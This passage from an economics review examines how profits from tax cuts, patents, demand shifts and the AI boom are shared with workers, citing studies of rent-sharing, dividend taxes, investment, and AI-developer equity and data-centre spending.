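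Bargaining is one of several reasons real employers depart from this. An engineer who could earn $100,000 elsewhere may bring her firm $160,000 a year. Any salary between those figures leaves both sides better off than if she quit, and an even split of the difference gives her $130,000. If a patent raises what she brings in to $200,000, an even split gives her $150,000. A union can bargain in the same way for a whole factory.

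Replacing people also costs money. While a job stands empty, the firm loses the profit the missing worker would have made, and then it has to train somebody new. The more profit a firm makes on each engineer, the more it is worth paying to keep her. Some employers can also pay workers less than they are worth to the firm, because the workers live far from the next employer or don't know of other openings. To grow, such a firm has to offer higher wages, and it usually ends up giving the same raise to its existing employees.

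Firms deduct wages before paying profit tax, so the tax rate changes what a raise costs the owner. A $1,000 raise costs the owner $600 at a 40% tax rate and $700 at 30%. A tax cut therefore gives owners more to share but also makes sharing more expensive. In the simplest model of wage bargaining, the two effects cancel and the tax rate does not affect pay. In other models Risch describes, a higher tax lowers pay, for example because firms cannot deduct all their costs.

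The amount of rent matters too, since a firm that earns only the normal return has nothing to share. The US Treasury assumes that 63% of the profit subject to corporate tax is above the normal return. Two studies that Risch cites estimated what companies would have paid under a tax that let them deduct all their investment at once, which would fall only on rents. It would have raised about as much as the actual corporate tax has since the mid-1990s. Most taxed corporate profit is therefore rent, like the software company's profit in the earlier example.

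### Small employers after the 1986 act

*Income Taxes and Entrepreneurs' Use of Labor* (Carroll, Holtz-Eakin and colleagues, 2000), an early study of owners and their payrolls, compared the tax returns of sole proprietors, people who own an unincorporated business alone, from before and after the 1986 tax cut. When a proprietor's net-of-tax share (the part of each extra dollar kept after tax) rose by 10%, the chance of having employees rose by about 12% (for example, from 20% to about 22%). Among proprietors who did have employees, the same change raised the typical wage bill by about 3.7%.

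This is the most encouraging result for trickle-down in the research on owners and their employees, because it involves new jobs at small businesses. But a proprietor's tax return doesn't show whether the wage bill grew because each worker earned more or because there were more workers. It also doesn't show whether the new employees would otherwise have been out of work or had moved from another firm. The comparison shares a weakness with Feldstein's, because the proprietors whose tax rates fell most had the highest incomes, and their businesses may have been growing faster anyway.

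### The tax rise of 2013

In 2013 the top personal tax rate rose by 4.6 percentage points for single people with taxable income above $400,000 and married couples above $450,000. Risch (2024), in *Does Taxing Business Owners Affect Employees?*, studied how this affected employees of S corporations, whose owners pay tax on the profit personally. He used federal tax records to link each firm to its employees, its owners and the owners' total household income, and these better records made a much cleaner comparison possible.

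The method works because two identical firms can face different tax rates, depending on their owners' other income. For example, two plumbing companies might each make their owner $300,000. One owner is married to a doctor who earns $250,000, and the other to a teacher who earns $50,000. Only the first couple's income is above $450,000, so only they pay the higher rate on the $100,000 above that threshold, which adds $4,600 to their tax. The plumbers at both firms are in lower tax brackets, where rates hardly changed. If pay at the first firm then grows more slowly than at the second, the owner's tax rise is the likely reason.

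Risch found that for each extra dollar of tax on a business, its employees' pay fell by 11 to 18 cents relative to pay at similar firms. In the plumbing example, that is about $500 to $830 a year for the whole staff. Employment did not change. Owners reduced pay mostly by holding back raises, and they bore the other 82 to 89 cents themselves. Pay was more closely related to the total tax bill than to the rate on the last dollar, which suggests that owners were sharing a smaller surplus and had not simply lost interest in expanding.

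The better-paid employees took nearly all of the loss. Risch's 2023 review puts the share borne by the top 30% of earners at about 85%, with no substantial effect on workers below the median, and the published 2024 paper attributes "essentially all" of the loss to that group. An earlier draft with the same title, Risch (2020), found the effect mainly among workers in the lower half of each firm's pay scale. The estimate of the total loss barely changed between versions, so it is more reliable than the estimate of how the loss was split among workers.

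If owners respond to a tax cut the way they responded to this tax rise, cutting their taxes by $1 million would raise their employees' pay by $110,000 to $180,000, and very little of that would go to workers with below-average wages.

### The corporate tax cut of 2017

The 2017 act lowered the corporate rate by 14 percentage points but the top rate on S corporation owners by only 2.6 points, or 10 points for those who qualified for the new deduction. Ordinary corporations, called C corporations in tax law, therefore got a bigger cut than S corporations of the same size in the same industry. Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers' Earnings*, compared the two groups using 2013 to 2019 tax records from 49,235 firms. Danny Yagan had earlier used the same kind of comparison for the 2003 dividend tax cut and found no effect on employees' pay.

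Before 2017, investment and pay had followed similar trends in the two groups. Afterwards, the C corporations' federal tax fell by about 26%, or roughly $1,200 per worker, relative to the S corporations'. Compared with the S corporations, the C corporations also increased their sales by 2.7%, employment by 1.3% and total payroll by 2.0%.

Average pay rose by 0.7%, but median pay at the same firms fell by 0.2%, too little to distinguish from zero. Changes elsewhere below the 90th percentile were also too small to distinguish from zero. Pay at the 95th percentile, about $171,000, rose by 1.2%, or about $2,100 a year. The five best-paid people at each firm, who averaged $375,000, gained 2.6%, or about $9,700.

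Kennedy and colleagues then looked for signs that these raises were shared rent. If the tax cut had made skilled workers more productive, firms should have offered more to new recruits as well. But among workers at the 95th percentile, those who stayed at the same firm gained 2.0%, while new hires gained almost nothing. Executives' raises also had little to do with their firms' sales growth, and controlling for that growth reduced the executive gain only from 2.6% to 2.0%. Both tests point to rent-sharing, though Kennedy and colleagues call them suggestive, since better management might take more than two years to increase sales.

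The comparison between firms would miss any gain that spread to both kinds, as could happen if C corporations competed for workers and S corporations had to match their pay. So Kennedy and colleagues also compared states, and industries within states, where C corporations made up a larger or smaller part of business. They did not find that median pay grew faster where more firms had received the big tax cut. The estimate is about zero, but its margin of error is wide enough to allow a rise of roughly 2%, or about $1,000 a year for a typical worker in the sample. New employees at C corporations came increasingly from S corporations, and unemployment was already at a 17-year low, so few of the extra jobs were likely to be new to the economy.

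Kennedy and colleagues divided up the gains by multiplying each group's share of C corporations' value added by the percentage rise in its income after personal taxes. Firm owners received 60% of the gains, executives 8% and other workers in the top tenth of the national wage distribution 32%. These high-paid workers got a large share despite small raises because they already received 44% of value added. The bottom 90% of earners got nothing through their pay, but this figure is partly an assumption, because Kennedy and colleagues set the group's response to exactly zero after finding no reliable change. The standard error on the group's share is 4 percentage points, so ordinary workers may have received a few per cent of the gains.

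Many workers also own shares, usually through pension funds. When Kennedy and colleagues assigned the owners' gains to households, 87% of the total gains went to the top tenth of earners and 13% to everyone else.

The study leaves out companies listed on the stock market and those with sales above $10 billion, which have no S corporation equivalents. It covers two years after the cut and ignores prices and changes in public spending. Kennedy and colleagues say more investment might raise productivity and wages over a longer period, or firms might use the money to replace workers and push wages down. Five years after the act, C corporations still had more capital and higher profits than comparable S corporations, but the difference in payrolls had narrowed. They think pandemic aid, which favoured S corporations, is probably the cause, so the later years can't show the tax cut's longer-term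 effect on wages.

### Executives, production workers and the German exception

Other studies put the workers' share anywhere up to 80%. Part of the variation comes from the kind of tax they examined. Eric Ohrn studied listed American companies that benefited from two tax breaks, one for buying equipment and one for producing goods in the United States. Christine Dobridge, Paul Landefeld and Jacob Mortenson, who later worked with Patrick Kennedy on the study of the 2017 act, looked at the second of these, the domestic production deduction. Carbonnier and colleagues studied a French tax credit whose size depended on how many low-paid workers a firm employed. Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch used some 6,800 changes in the business tax rates that German towns set for themselves. The main results, mostly as Risch's review reports them, are these:

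| Study | Amount reaching employees | Who got it, or bore the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Ohrn | 17 to 25 cents per dollar of tax saved, counting executives only | The five best-paid executives |
| Dobridge and colleagues (2021) | About 80% | About half to the top 1% within each firm, three quarters to the top 10% |
| Carbonnier and colleagues | About half | High-skilled occupations |
| Fuest and colleagues | About half | Mainly low- and medium-skilled workers |

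The executives in Ohrn's study got at least as much from each dollar as entire workforces did in Risch's. They also gained more at companies with weak governance, where boards were presumably less able to refuse them. This fits Piketty and colleagues' account of bargaining at the top. It also means that a firm can share its gains with employees even if only its executives benefit.

Of the American results, the one for the production deduction is the best for ordinary workers. If employees got 80 cents of each dollar saved and the top tenth of each firm took three quarters of that, the other nine tenths got about 20 cents. But a firm could claim the deduction only on goods it produced in the United States, which gave it a reason to expand production, so some of the extra pay probably came from higher demand for labour and not from firms sharing their gains. A general cut in tax on profits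 gives firms less reason to expand production.

The French result is more discouraging. Parliament tied the tax break to low-paid work, so firms with many low-paid employees got the most money. They passed half of it on to engineers, managers and other skilled staff, but the gains did not reach the low-paid employees.

The exception is Germany, where employees bore about half the burden of local business tax rises through lower pay. The low-skilled, the young and women bore more than their share. The effect was larger at plants with collective wage agreements. Where a union bargains for all employees over the firm's surplus, a smaller surplus lowers everyone's pay, and a larger one might raise it. Kennedy and colleagues offer two other explanations for why their own results differ. Workers may bear a larger share of a tax rise than they receive of a tax cut, and many of the German employees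 worked for small firms and could not easily move.

Few American private-sector workers have a union to bargain for them, so the American studies are the better guide to the United States. Still, the German evidence shows that how shared gains are divided depends partly on institutions a country can change.

### When the gain comes from an invention or a new customer

These studies all examine tax changes. The closest evidence on gains from a new technology comes from patents. In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Kline, Petkova, Williams and colleagues (2019) linked American patent applications to the tax records of the firms that filed them. They compared firms whose application the patent office initially allowed with similar firms whose application it initially rejected. The rejected firms show roughly what would have happened to the others without a patent.

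Kline and colleagues found that patents with little expected value had no detectable effect. Valuable patents raised output per worker and led firms to hire, and employees received about 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus. Those who had been at the firm since the application received about twice that share, while new recruits earned no more than they would have without the patent. According to Risch's review, the gains went mostly to the top quarter of earners at each firm, and company officers did particularly well. Kline and colleagues conclude that firms shared their gains with the experienced employees who would be hardest to replace.

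A patent may also make skilled people more productive than others, which would favour them even without bargaining. Wang and Young (2025), in *The Distributional Effects of Firm Demand Changes*, avoided this problem by studying changes in demand unrelated to the firm's technology. For example, if one American shoemaker exports to France and another to Japan, and the French start buying more shoes, only the first gets new business. They used linked tax records for S corporations, which employ 27% of American workers.

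When an increase in demand raised workers' income by 1%, owners' income rose by 9%. Owners received 83% of the total gain. The top 1% of the national income distribution got 58%, and the bottom half got 9%. These were mostly small firms, with 35 to 55 employees on average, so concentrated gains are not limited to very large companies. In a broader sample, with a less precise measure of changes in demand, the top 1% got about 30%. Many owners pay themselves a salary, and Wang and Young warn that counting those salaries as workers' pay would have overstated the workers' share by about 40%.

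When a firm's value added rose by about 14%, workers got 10% of the gain, but they bore 26% of the loss when it fell by the same amount, mainly because some of them lost their jobs. Most bargaining theories predict that the two shares will be equal.

This asymmetry matters whenever a technology moves business from one firm to another. If an accounting firm uses AI to win clients from a rival, and $10 million of income moves with them, the rival's workers lose about $2.6 million and the winner's workers gain about $1 million. Total income has not changed, but about $1.6 million has shifted from workers to owners. The exact numbers would depend on the firms, but the pattern suggests that competition between firms using AI could shift income from workers to owners even before AI replaces any workers.

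### Employees of AI developers

AI developers share their gains with staff, mainly through equity. Anthropic's registration documents list about 1.8 billion employee stock options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so these were worth about $80 each on average when the company went public at $83. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) puts the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, although some of the shares belong to people who have left.

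A few days later, a headline on Fore (2026), *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.*, put the staff's total gain at $430 billion. The difference may come from including the stakes of the seven co-founders, about $20 billion each, and using the first day's closing price of $97.17, which together bring the total to roughly that amount. The smaller figure better measures what a company shares with employees, since the founders are owners in the ordinary sense.

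At the offer price, $232 billion was about 15% of the company's value. That is close to the 11 to 18 cents per dollar that Risch found after the 2013 tax rise and about half the 30 cents from the patent study. The comparison is rough because it leaves out salaries and cash bonuses, and the staff took some of the $232 billion as ordinary pay. People who joined a young company for options might have ended up with nothing. Part of their gain compensated them for taking that risk, as did part of the investors' gain.

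Most of it is also still unrealized. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results.

The gains are spread unevenly among staff, as they were in the tax studies. Cameron reports estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and about 600 early employees hold more than $100 million, while Fore puts the second group at at least 400. If the 600 figure is right, about a ninth of the staff hold at least $60 billion, more than a quarter of the total. The 2,500 or so people below $10 million can together hold no more than $25 billion. But nearly everyone at Anthropic became a millionaire on paper, so even those who gained least are far ahead of the median American worker. The people who gained most joined early, as in the patent study, where long-serving employees took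 the gains and new recruits got none.

The tax studies are a poor guide to how many workers would benefit if AI developers shared their gains with employees. The average firm in Kennedy and colleagues' sample had 472 employees and sales of $137 million in 2016, or about $290,000 per worker. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, which at an annual rate is nearly $13 million per employee. That is more than forty times as much, before allowing for ten years of inflation. Corporations employ about 70% of American workers, so a corporate tax cut goes to firms where most people work, while AI developers employ a tiny share by comparison.

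If a developer of Anthropic's size earned $10 billion of rent in a year and shared 30% of it, the rate in the patent study, its staff would get $3 billion. That is about $566,000 for each of its 5,300 employees, but it would be only about $19 each if divided among the roughly 160 million American workers. Even if the developer shared all $10 billion with those workers, they would get an average of $62.50 each. Giving every American worker a $1,000 raise at the 30% sharing rate would take about $533 billion of rent a year.

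No AI developer is near that yet. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 but made an operating loss. The two figures differ partly because paying staff in shares uses no cash. Nvidia earns much more, with a profit of $59.7 billion in a single quarter. At that pace for a year, a 30% share spread over the whole US workforce would come to about $450 per worker. Rent-sharing would not spread it that way, because Nvidia's profits go to its own shareholders and staff.

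Firms also tend to share gains only with their own employees. *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure* (Goldschmidt and Schmieder, 2017) followed German cleaners, guards and other support workers whose employers moved their jobs to contractors. Their pay fell by roughly 10% to 15% compared with similar workers whose jobs stayed in-house. A cleaner at an AI developer's office or a technician at a rented data centre usually works for another company, so neither benefits when the developer's share price rises.

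On this route, the tax studies make AI look better for workers than it is. As they found, employees of a successful firm gain and the best-placed gain most, and AI developers have shared more money per employee than any firm in those studies. But a sharing rate of 10% or 30% helps workers in general only if the firms with the rents employ many of them.

Businesses that buy AI employ a lot of people, so any rents they earn from it could reach many more workers. But firms have mostly shared such gains with the employees who were hardest to replace. If a bank uses AI for part of its analysts' work, those analysts may become easier to replace, and the bank could then share less of its profit with them even as that profit rises.

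## What owners did with the money: investment, payouts and spending

A company that shares 10% or 30% of a gain with its staff leaves the rest with its owners. That money can still reach other workers if the owners invest it in new buildings and equipment or spend it on goods and services. President George W. Bush made the investment argument in 2003, when he asked Congress to cut the tax on dividends, the profits a company pays out to its shareholders. In a speech quoted in *Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy* (Yagan, 2015), he promised "capital to build factories, to buy equipment, hire more people".

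After the cut, companies paid their shareholders more, but the best comparison shows no extra investment. Tax breaks for buying new equipment did more to raise investment. AI companies needed no tax cut to start spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, though about three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports.

### The cost of capital

The cost of capital is what a new machine must earn before tax to leave shareholders the normal return after it. Yagan uses a formula that Mihir Desai and Austan Goolsbee applied to the 2003 cut:

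cost of capital = r ÷ ( (1 − c) × [ p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × (1 − g) ] )

Here r is the return available elsewhere, c is the corporate tax rate and d is the tax rate on dividends. The company pays out a share p of its profit and keeps the rest, which raises the value of its shares. Shareholders owe tax on that increase at rate g. Because they pay it only when they sell, perhaps many years later, Desai and Goolsbee set g at a quarter of the official capital gains rate. They set p at one half.

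Suppose r is 5%. In early 2003 the corporate rate was 35% and the capital gains rate was 20%, a quarter of which is 5%. With the top dividend rate at 38.6%, the part in square brackets is 0.5 × 0.614 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.782. The cost of capital is then 5% ÷ (0.65 × 0.782), about 9.8%. Cutting the dividend rate to 15% raises the part in brackets to 0.9 and lowers the cost of capital to about 8.5%. A factory extension that would earn 9% is therefore worth building only after the cut.

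Kevin Hassett and Glenn Hubbard reviewed earlier studies and concluded that investment rises by 0.5% to 1% for each 1% fall in the cost of capital. In this example the cost falls by 13%, so investment should rise by about 7% to 13%.

### Why some economists expected no effect

The formula describes a company that raises money by selling new shares. Suppose an investor can put $100 into such a company, which will earn 7% after corporate tax and pay it all out. She would keep $4.30 a year at the old dividend tax rate and $5.95 at the new one. If she could keep $5 a year elsewhere, she would invest in the company only at the new rate. Economists call this the traditional view of dividend taxes.

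An established company can invest the profit it already has. If it pays out $100 at the old tax rate, the shareholder keeps $61.40, which grows to $64.47 in a year at 5%. If the company instead invests the $100 at 5% and pays out $105 a year later, she ends up with the same $64.47. After the tax cut, she ends up with $89.25 either way. Both before and after the cut, the company's investment has to return 5% to match an immediate payout, so the cut makes the shareholder about $25 richer but gives the company no new reason to invest.

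Under this second account, known as the new view, money already inside a company is subject to the dividend tax whenever the company pays it out to shareholders. Both views can be right, but about different companies. A start-up with no profit has to sell shares, while a hardware chain that has made money for decades does not.

### The 2003 cut in the dividend tax

National figures could not show whether the tax cut raised investment. US business investment rose 31% in the five years after the cut, but it had risen 34% in the five years after the early-1990s recession, when Congress made no such cut.

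Yagan used S corporations as a comparison group because they went through the same recovery without the tax cut. Their shareholders, unlike those of ordinary C corporations, do not pay tax on dividends. The two kinds of company often compete directly, as Home Depot, a C corporation, does with Menards, an S corporation. The study covers tax returns from 1996 to 2008 for 73,188 private companies with assets between $1 million and $1 billion. Companies of that size employ more than half of American private-sector workers.

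Investment at the two kinds of company had moved together before 2003 and continued to do so afterwards. C corporations had been investing about 24 cents a year for each dollar of buildings and equipment they owned. Yagan estimates that the tax cut lowered that figure by 0.02 cents, which is effectively zero. The margin of error allows for a rise of at most about 3%, less than half the smallest increase the formula predicts.

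He found no effect on employees' pay either, and could rule out a rise of more than about 1.5%. However, his measure of pay excludes company officers. Executives gained most in the studies of other tax cuts, so his measure would miss a similar raise for them in 2003.

Companies did respond to the dividend tax cut. Payouts to shareholders, including share buybacks, rose by 21% at C corporations relative to S corporations in 2003. The increase was small in dollars, at about $60,000 for the average company, which invested about $2.2 million a year. Companies could have funded it by holding a little less cash. Some of it may also have been salary relabeled as dividends, because owners who ran their own companies had less reason to take profit as salary once dividends were taxed less.

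Listed companies also paid out more after the 2003 dividend tax cut. Chetty and Saez (2005), in *Dividend Taxes and Corporate Behavior*, found that their dividends rose 20% and that the number of companies paying any dividend grew after falling for more than two decades. The 1986 tax act had also cut the top rate on dividends sharply, but Chetty and Saez (2004), in *Do Dividend Payments Respond to Taxes?*, found that it led mainly to a burst of one-off payments. The 2003 response was strongest at companies whose executives owned many shares and so stood to gain personally from the dividends.

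Chetty and Saez also found that only companies with weak growth forecasts raised their payouts. They took this as a sign that money was moving to better uses, because companies with few good projects were handing cash to shareholders who could invest it elsewhere. Yagan looked for such a shift among private companies. If it had happened, the groups of companies that raised payouts least should have sold the most new shares. He saw no such pattern, though his estimates were imprecise. Comparing companies cannot show what shareholders did with the money.

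The 2003 cut may have been an unusually weak test because Congress set it to expire in 2009. A factory that takes years to pay off gains little from a tax rate that might not last, so companies might have responded more to a permanent cut. Yagan replies that no Congress can promise a permanent cut. The low top rate in the 1986 act had no expiry date, yet Congress raised it within a few years. Yagan's sample also consists mostly of mature companies, with a median age of 22 years, and the new view describes such companies best.

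### Tax cuts that did raise investment

Congress was using another tax break in the same years. Normally a company that buys a machine deducts the cost from its taxable profit over several years. Under "bonus depreciation" it can deduct more of the cost at once. If a company that pays 35% tax buys a $1 million machine, deducting $200,000 a year for five years saves it $70,000 each year, together worth about $307,000 today at 7% interest. Deducting everything now saves $350,000. The faster deduction is like a discount of about $43,000 on the machine, and only companies that buy equipment get it.

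Eric Zwick and James Mahon studied bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner, using tax data on more than 120,000 firms in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (2017). The tax break raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to equipment that did not qualify, by 10.4% between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. Small firms responded almost twice as strongly as large ones. Firms responded when the break cut their taxes immediately but not when the saving came in later years, which suggests that many were short of money. Some may also have bought equipment early that they would have bought anyway, which would make the long-run effect smaller.

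These studies point to the difference between rewarding old capital and making new capital cheaper. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from factories it built long ago and buys $1 million of new equipment. Cutting its tax rate from 35% to 21% saves it $1.4 million a year, nearly all of it on profit from the old factories. The faster deduction would save it $43,000, all of it on the new equipment. The rate cut also encourages investment by making future factories more profitable, but the government gives up far more revenue for each extra machine.

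The 2017 act lowered the corporate rate and let firms immediately deduct the full cost of equipment. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Matthew Smith, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimated in *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* (2024) that firms with an average-sized tax cut raised their US investment by about 20% compared with firms whose taxes did not change. The growth that Kennedy and colleagues found at C corporations after 2017 is consistent with this estimate. In a review of the evidence, Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick concluded that faster deductions bring more investment per dollar of lost revenue than a lower rate does.

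The strongest evidence that shareholder tax cuts can raise investment comes from South Korea. The capital gains tax on a Korean company's shares depends on its size, and a 2014 reform moved some companies into the lower rate. Moon (2022), in *Capital Gains Taxes and Real Corporate Investment*, found that these companies increased investment by 34 log points, or about 40%, compared with companies whose rate stayed the same. They also issued more new shares, raising an extra 9 cents for each dollar of revenue. The effects were larger at companies that seemed short of cash and at those that later listed on the stock market.

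The traditional view predicts this result. Korean companies that needed outside money got more of it when their shareholders' tax fell, while the typical American company in Yagan's study could invest from its own profit. The Korean reform affected only some companies, so its effect on total investment was much smaller. *Capital Gains Taxation and Investment Dynamics*, which models the same reform, estimates that cutting the rate from 24% to 10% raised total Korean investment by 2.6% at first and 1.7% in the long run.

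### How much the rich spend

Owners who do not invest their gains in new equipment can spend them or save them. Saving can pay for new factories too, but only if somebody borrows the money to build them. Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi, in *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (2020), found that the top 1% of Americans saved much more from the 1980s on, and that investment did not rise with their saving. The money was instead lent to the government and to less wealthy households. Some of the gains at the top therefore reached other people, but as loans they had to repay with interest.

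For AI, the more relevant question is what people do when their shares gain value. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), compared parts of the United States where residents hold far more shares with parts where they hold fewer. When the national market rises, residents of the areas with more shares gain more wealth, for reasons unrelated to local business. Jobs and total pay then grew faster in those areas in industries that serve local customers, such as restaurants and shops, but not in industries that sell to the whole country, such as manufacturing. This suggests that local spending was the cause.

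From these responses they estimated that people spend about 3.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, a briefing from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, uses about 2 cents, and at least twice that for housing wealth. At these rates a shareholder who gains $1 million spends an extra $20,000 to $32,000 a year. Most of the gain stays in the portfolio, but the extra spending helps pay workers such as waiters and builders.

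Both figures are averages over all shareholders, and the very rich probably spend less of each dollar. At 2 cents, each of Anthropic's co-founders would have to spend about $400 million a year.

### Jobs around high-technology companies

People who work for successful technology companies also spend much of their pay close to home. In *The New Geography of Jobs* (2012), the Berkeley economist Enrico Moretti argued that each new high-technology job in an American city eventually creates five others there, for lawyers and teachers as well as waiters and hairdressers. People have often cited his figure to argue for subsidising such companies.

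Other researchers have found much smaller multipliers. Neil Lee and Stephen Clarke, in *Do Low-Skilled Workers Gain from High-Tech Employment Growth?* (2019), estimated that ten new high-technology jobs in Britain create about seven local service jobs, six of them for low-skilled workers. More low-skilled people found work, but their average pay fell because the new jobs paid badly, and it fell further after housing costs. In the United States, Timothy Bartik and Nathan Sotherland of the Upjohn Institute also put typical multipliers well below the highest claims.

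A city that attracts software companies may be attracting restaurants for other reasons, so a simple comparison may overstate how many restaurant jobs the software companies create. Some of the new waiters will also have left jobs in other towns, and a local multiplier includes them as gains even though their moves add no jobs nationally.

Studies of stock market listings also disagree. Alexander Butler, Larry Fauver and Ioannis Spyridopoulos found that local employment, consumer spending and house prices rise after a company in the area goes public. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues, in *Initial Public Offerings and the Local Economy*, found signs that the newly listed company crowds out other local businesses.

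Anthropic's 5,300 employees would support about 3,700 other jobs with the British multiplier and about 26,500 with Moretti's, which is still very few for a whole country. Past multipliers may be too low for Anthropic, because its staff hold shares worth about $232 billion. If they could sell freely and behaved like average shareholders, they would spend an extra $5 billion to $7 billion a year. Where builders cannot add houses quickly, part of that spending would go to existing homeowners.

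### Why AI companies are investing

AI compares favourably with the tax cuts on investment. American spending on data centres, and on the computers and communications equipment in them, has reached about $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* by the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026). Some of this spending would have happened without AI, so Furman counts only the amount above the 2015–2022 trend as the boom. That amount was 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

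The AI investment boom is large by historical standards, and analysts expect it to grow. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, gives the consensus forecast that the biggest cloud companies alone will invest about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4% in 2025. Investment by telephone and fibre-optic companies peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, just before their boom collapsed. Company figures are an imperfect guide to AI investment because they include spending unrelated to AI and omit data centres that the companies lease (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*).

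Companies are building so much because they expect high returns on new equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that one advanced rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install, including the building, power supply and cooling, and about $200,000 a year to run. Cloud companies were quoting rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for such a rack, so an owner who rented it out all year at those prices would recover the cost in less than a year. Actual returns are lower because large customers negotiate discounts and rents will fall as better chips arrive. But a fall in the cost of capital from 9.8% to 8.5% would matter little to a company that expects anything close to a one-year payback.

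AI investment therefore doesn't show that the 2003 argument was right. Companies are building data centres because they expect them to be profitable, not because their owners first became richer. The owners are richer because other investors expect the same profits.

High share prices do help companies that need outside money. Anthropic raised about $91 billion by selling new shares, which gave the buyers about 6% of the company. At a fifth of the valuation, raising the same amount would have meant giving them about 30%. The traditional view describes companies like this. The big cloud companies at first paid for most of their building out of profit, as the new view describes, but that is changing. A Columbia Business School account of research by its professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh reports growing use of private lenders and property investors. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected $2.9 trillion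 of data-centre spending worldwide through 2028 and thought companies would have to borrow about $1.5 trillion of it, according to Zawya.

### Who gets paid to build data centres

About two thirds of the $4.5 million for the AI rack goes on the servers. Most of their chips come from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and much of the assembly happens outside the United States. Carpinelli and colleagues found that American server imports in the first nine months of 2025 were almost double those of a year earlier, and came largely from Mexico and Vietnam. Furman assumes that the United States imports nearly 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and about 10% of the construction. He puts the overall imported share at 75% and thinks it could be higher.

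Electricians, builders and power companies get most of their income from the smaller domestic part. Data-centre construction jobs also end when a project is finished, unless companies keep building.

American shareholders benefit more from the imports than American factory workers do. When a cloud company buys an Nvidia server assembled in Mexico, trade statistics record an import, but much of the price becomes Nvidia's profit. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that national accounts may miss some of that American income. Some of the money goes toward higher prices. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that memory chips have become more expensive as demand has outrun supply. Two South Korean companies make about 70% of the world's supply of the main type.

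### The effect on American output

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to compare the economy's actual path with one without the data-centre boom. He estimates that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026 and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. The extra spending came to 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, such as servers, which GDP does not count.

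Including the rise in AI share prices, the total effect is about 0.6% higher GDP and 0.3 points lower unemployment, which means roughly half a million people are in work who would otherwise be looking for it. The research on the 2003 dividend cut found no comparable gains for workers.

Other estimates are larger, mostly because they measure something else. In 2025 Furman himself calculated that growth in the first half of that year would have been only 0.1%, at an annual rate, without data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). That figure did not subtract imports. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted them and found that technology investment accounted for about 20% of growth in the first nine months of 2025. Slok estimates that AI investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to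 EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. Furman's 0.3% is the total gain since 2024, while Slok's figure is a contribution to the growth rate.

Furman's 0.6% estimate may be too low. Furman cautions in *What If?* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses to any change, partly because its estimates come from calm periods. The 0.6% also covers only the extra spending, not any productivity gains from using AI.

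The AI boom may also be taking resources from other industries, as Krugman argues. Investment other than in computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, spending on commercial and industrial building other than data centres and power projects fell by 13%, and spending on factories fell by 22%. Furman thinks the economy was already close to full employment, so the boom leads the Fed to keep interest rates higher, which discourages house building in particular. In his simulation, the boom raises the Fed's rate by about 0.35 percentage points.

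But the fall in other investment has several possible causes. The Economic Policy Institute blames higher interest rates and uncertainty over tariffs, deportations and the Fed's independence. Furman's simulation accounts for the higher interest rates and still shows a net gain in output. The national figures don't show whether data centres employ as many building workers as the factories and offices that are not being built would have.

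### Spending out of AI share gains

Furman estimates that rising AI share prices have raised output as much as all the AI building has. Seven companies account for about 40% of the rise in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, a set of Economic Policy Institute slides by Bivens, attributes 50% to 60% of the rise to a wider group of AI-related shares.

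University of Hawaii economists similarly found that higher share values had helped support consumer spending (UH News, *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom*, 2026). They concluded that without AI, US growth would be slower but the country would not be in recession. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) estimated that AI investment and spending from technology share wealth together accounted for about a third of American growth in late 2025.

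These estimates apply a spending rate from earlier decades, such as 2 or 3 cents on the dollar, to the rise in share prices. They don't measure what owners of AI shares buy. The true rate for AI gains could be lower, because so few people hold most of the shares. AI has raised American household wealth by more than 7%, according to the consultancy Oxford Economics, but mostly for people on high incomes. Pringle (2026) reports in *Get used to the K-shaped economy* that the consultancy's chief executive expects spending out of that wealth to widen the gap between rich and poor until about 2035.

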